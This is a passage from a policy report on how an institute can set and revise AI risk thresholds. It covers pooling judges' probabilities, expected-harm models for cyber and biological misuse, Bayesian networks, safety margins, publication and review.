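Different safeguards can have different triggers. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies use a threshold as a tripwire and refuse to release a model that crosses it, while others use a ladder on which each step brings more safeguards. A ladder fits the formula better. Keeping detailed records of how customers use a model is cheap, so the ratio might be 1 to 49, which gives a trigger of 2%. Refusing release is expensive, so the ratio might be 1 to 3, which gives a trigger of 25%. For each safeguard, M should include only the harm that safeguard would prevent.

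One weakness of the formula is that it treats a risk slightly above the tolerated level the same as one a hundred times higher. An institute worried about extreme outcomes can also ask its judges how likely the risk is to be at least ten times the tolerated level, and set a lower trigger for that.

### Three judges and four levels of capability

Suppose an institute describes four levels of help with biology, from explaining published methods (level 1) to guiding a beginner through a whole project (level 4). The three judges from the earlier examples each estimate the probability that a model at each level would exceed the tolerated risk. The numbers in the table are percentages.

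| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Judge C | 5 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 3.1 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 43.9 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 2.7 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 33.3 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 2.2 | 4.9 | 9.6 | 25.9 |

The judges' scores on seed questions give performance weights of 0.64, 0 and 0.36 (the table uses the unrounded values). With a 10% trigger and the same answers from the judges, the threshold is level 2 under performance weights and level 3 under equal weights. It is level 4 under the logarithmic pool, which falls just short of the trigger at level 3.

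### When the method decides the answer

The institute should start with the method it announced before seeing the estimates. Here that method should be the equal-weight linear pool, because no seed questions closely resemble a question about catastrophic risk. This pool gives level 3.

An institute should then work out how much extra loss to expect from its threshold if another method were right. Suppose a false alarm is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 9. At level 3, equal weights put the probability at 14.7%, so the expected loss is 0.147 × 9, or 1.32, from not acting and 0.85 from acting. If the equal weights are right, an institute that waits until level 4 has an extra expected loss of 0.47 on a level 3 model. The next table shows the largest extra expected loss on a single model for each threshold.

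| Threshold | If performance weights are right | If equal weights are right | If the logarithmic pool is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Level 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Level 4 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0 |

Level 3 is the safest choice, since the loss from choosing it is at most 0.04 of the loss from a false alarm, whichever method is right. The differences are small near the trigger because acting and waiting have almost the same expected loss at that point. The calculation won't always favour the announced method. If it shows a large possible loss, the institute should delay the decision, collect more evidence and use temporary safeguards while it does so.

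The threshold also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss were 11 times as bad, rather than nine times, the trigger would fall to 8.3%, and equal weights would also put the threshold at level 2. Few public bodies could say with confidence that the right ratio is nine rather than 11. A sensible compromise is to require the cheaper safeguards from level 2 and the expensive ones from level 3.

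The institute should also find out why the judges disagree. At level 3, B says 2% and C says 30%. If B thinks beginners will fail in the laboratory even with a model's help, and C disagrees, another uplift trial would do more to settle the threshold than any choice of weights.

### From expected harm to a probability

In the example, the judges estimated the probability directly. Analysts can also calculate it from a risk model, usually one based on expected harm:

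expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The earlier biological example used the same kind of multiplication but counted attacks instead of deaths or dollars. If there are two serious attempts a year and one in 200 completed weapons leads to an attack, an uplift of 5 percentage points adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.005, or 1 in 2,000, to the yearly chance of an attack. That is half the tolerated 1 in 1,000.

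But suppose the specialists also see a 5% chance that there are ten attempts a year, and an independent 10% chance that one weapon in 50 leads to an attack. Either would push the risk above the tolerated level. The chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. A rule that requires safeguards when there is a 10% chance of exceeding the tolerated level would therefore apply, even though the best estimate of the risk is half that level.

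When there are more factors, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the judges' distributions, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. Analysts then compare the share of results above the tolerated level, which is the estimated probability, with the trigger. Murray and colleagues want this kind of calculation to support statements such as "90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion" for a model with a given test score.

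### A common floor for cyber risk

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) uses expected harm to compare companies' differently worded thresholds. It also proposes common floors, minimum thresholds that would apply to every company.

Their cyber model starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divides this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of them successful, and $4 million of damage per success, for a total of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts, 60% of them successful, causing another $12 billion of damage. Across all ten kinds of attack, they estimate that this access would add $67.9 billion of damage a year.

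The result depends heavily on who can use the model. In their calculation, letting anyone download it doubles the added harm, and limiting access to vetted customers cuts it to about $0.3 billion. They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident rather than a year's total. To keep the yearly total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

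Anterola and colleagues say that most of these inputs are their own estimates, including the split among attacks, the number of extra attempts and the effect of limiting access. Even the $500 billion could be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate the success rate for attacks on large companies in two ways, which give 60% and 8.4%. Their $12 billion covers only the extra attempts. If the existing gangs also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the increase would be $32 billion.

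The floor they propose is based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, so it doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model reaches the floor if it completes the whole attack even once, using at most 100 million tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, did so in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview, released the same month, did so in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. A common floor would have applied to both models, but only OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold. OpenAI added safeguards, while Anthropic's policy didn't require any response to Mythos Preview, the more capable model.

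Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that the decision doesn't rest on one lucky run. But with the interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. For the lower end to be above 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts, which Mythos Preview achieved and GPT-5.5 did not. Ten attempts can also miss a real ability, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten.

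The harm model and the floor also imply different thresholds. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, which the simulated attack doesn't test. An AI model that never completed the simulated attack but helped just as much with those crimes would still add about $50 billion a year by the same calculation. The floor is useful for detecting one dangerous ability, but an institute shouldn't present it as the point where expected harm becomes intolerable. Leading models had already passed it by April 2026, so the thresholds that matter now are the higher ones that Anterola and colleagues outline, for finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended systems.

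### Why biology has no floor yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. If an attacker has several ways through a stage, only one has to work, so two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance of getting through (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

They don't put numbers into this model because the evidence is too thin. Records of cybercrime can show that an estimate is wrong, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. They also found no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and relevant to every stage. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus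 4.5. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a floor would look like but don't set one. An institute would collect judges' estimates for each stage, run a simulation, and act if the 90th percentile of the results showed AI at least doubling an attacker's chance of success. A 10% chance of such a doubling would therefore be enough to trigger action. This implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, although they don't discuss how bad either error would be.

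They would also count the result only if the help came mainly in the physical and hands-on stages, since models are already good at the planning stages. This condition is questionable because the chances of success at each stage multiply, so doubling the chance in planning raises the overall chance as much as doubling it in the laboratory. It is reasonable to ignore a stage where AI can't help any further, but not the help it has already given there compared with a world without AI.

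Their floor for AI that automates AI research measures the pace of progress instead of harm. It would apply if a model sped up progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend. The companies should all be able to accept this floor because it is the least demanding reading of their own thresholds. However, it would apply only after a developer had made 15 months' normal progress in three months, which is late.

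### Updating the estimate with a Bayesian network

Somebody has to revise an expected-harm calculation when new evidence arrives. The white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which make those revisions automatically. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts influence which. Each fact has a probability for every combination of values of the facts that influence it.

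In a small invented network, specialists think there is a 10% chance that a new model can run a convincing phishing campaign by itself. They put the chance that its risk exceeds the tolerated level at 40% if it can and 5% if it can't. The overall probability that the risk exceeds that level is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 8.5%, which is below a 10% trigger.

The model then passes a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and others pass 30%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. The probability of excessive risk becomes 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 14%, so the institute acts. If the model had failed, the probability of excessive risk would have fallen to about 5.5%.

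The network also shows which estimates affect the decision. If the specialists had said 20% instead of 40% for a capable model, passing the test would have raised the probability only to 8.75%, and the institute wouldn't have acted. The institute therefore has good reason to question the specialists more closely about that number. Analysts can also work backwards by supposing that the risk is excessive and asking which ability most likely caused it.

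Jackson and colleagues use phishing to illustrate what evidence could go into a real network, but they don't propose a definitive threshold. In one study they cite, an automated system got 54% of its targets to click on a link, the same rate as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Counts of phishing attacks are harder to use as evidence. Recorded attacks rose from about 275,000 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the totals don't show how much of the increase AI caused.

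Bayesian networks handle connected events better than Anterola and colleagues' model, which adds up the ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, even though stolen passwords often lead to ransomware. But judges have to supply more for a network, including 16 probabilities for a fact with four yes-or-no influences, and someone has to check regularly that the arrows still make sense. There is also no record of AI catastrophes to test the network against. An institute could start with expected harm and build a network for cyber risk, where new evidence arrives often enough to justify the work.

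### How much margin to leave

A safety margin should cover only the errors that the judges' probabilities leave out. If the judges have already allowed for tests that understate a model's ability, lowering the threshold for the same reason counts that error twice. The institute should tell the judges beforehand which uncertainties to include.

Better measurement can replace some of the margin. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. In the earlier uplift trial, the top of the interval was above the 10-point limit. If the estimate stayed at 7, the trial would need about 700 people in each group instead of 100 to bring the top below 10. That is expensive, but a developer that wants to avoid safeguards could pay for it, provided someone else runs the trial.

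Models can also do more when people spend more on running them. In the research behind the 32-step test, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Testers should use the largest budget that a serious attacker could afford. If they can't, the margin has to cover what the model could do with that larger budget.

A threshold needs a separate margin for progress between tests. On the 32-step test, Anthropic's models went from an average of 11 steps to 22 in 134 days, or about 2.5 steps a month. Suppose an institute requires safeguards at 28 steps and tests a developer's best model every three months. At that pace, the next model could gain seven or eight steps before the next test, so the developer should have its safeguards ready once a model reaches about 20. Models with the same average can still differ in important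 ways. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, requires companies to plan for this kind of progress by estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They may use ranges, probability distributions or outside forecasts. Between full assessments, they must also run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as a date or an amount of training computation. An institute could ask its forecasters for the same dates and use them to set the margin.

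### What to publish

The institute should publish enough for an outsider to repeat the calculation. That means the exact questions it asked the judges, the tolerance and who set it, the ratio of F to M, each judge's estimates, and the results under every pooling method it considered. It should list the margin separately, so that readers can see how much of the threshold comes from caution. It should withhold any details that would help an attacker, as well as the test questions, because developers could train their models on them.

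Judges who disagree with the result should be able to publish their reasons beside it. The Bank of England similarly reports how each member of its interest-rate committee voted and why. A dissent is most useful when it includes a prediction. In the four-level example, B might write that fewer than 5% of novices will complete a laboratory procedure with a level 3 model, and C that more than 20% will. The next trial would show who was closer, and later panels could use its result for a seed question.

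CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that criteria set in advance prevent companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Publishing the threshold in advance likewise prevents an institute from adjusting it under pressure from a company or a minister. When the institute does change the threshold, it can follow the European Commission's rule for company frameworks, which requires a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

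### When to reopen the question

The institute should decide in advance which events will lead it to reconvene the panel and, where it can, how large a change is needed. With equal weights, the pooled estimate at level 2 is 8.7%. If B's estimate rose from 1% to 6%, the pooled estimate would pass 10% and the threshold would move down a level. A trial in which many more novices succeeded than B expected would therefore justify asking the judges again.

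Other events should reopen it regardless of what the judges expected. These include a serious attack in which AI gave real help, a way around safeguards that the panel had assumed would hold, and a plan to let anyone download a model that the panel had assessed only behind a company's controls. When the leading models score close to the maximum on a test, as they do on Cybench, the test can no longer show whether they are improving, so the institute also needs a new one.

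New evidence can also justify a looser threshold. If sellers of synthetic DNA begin to screen every order, or software companies use AI to fix flaws faster than attackers find them, the same capability may become less dangerous. The institute should be able to tighten a threshold provisionally within days, but loosen it only after the full panel has answered again. If nothing prompts an earlier review, the threshold should come up for review after six months.

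A developer whose model is about to cross the threshold has an incentive to ask for a review. The institute should accept any new evidence the developer offers, but keep the existing threshold in force until the review is finished.
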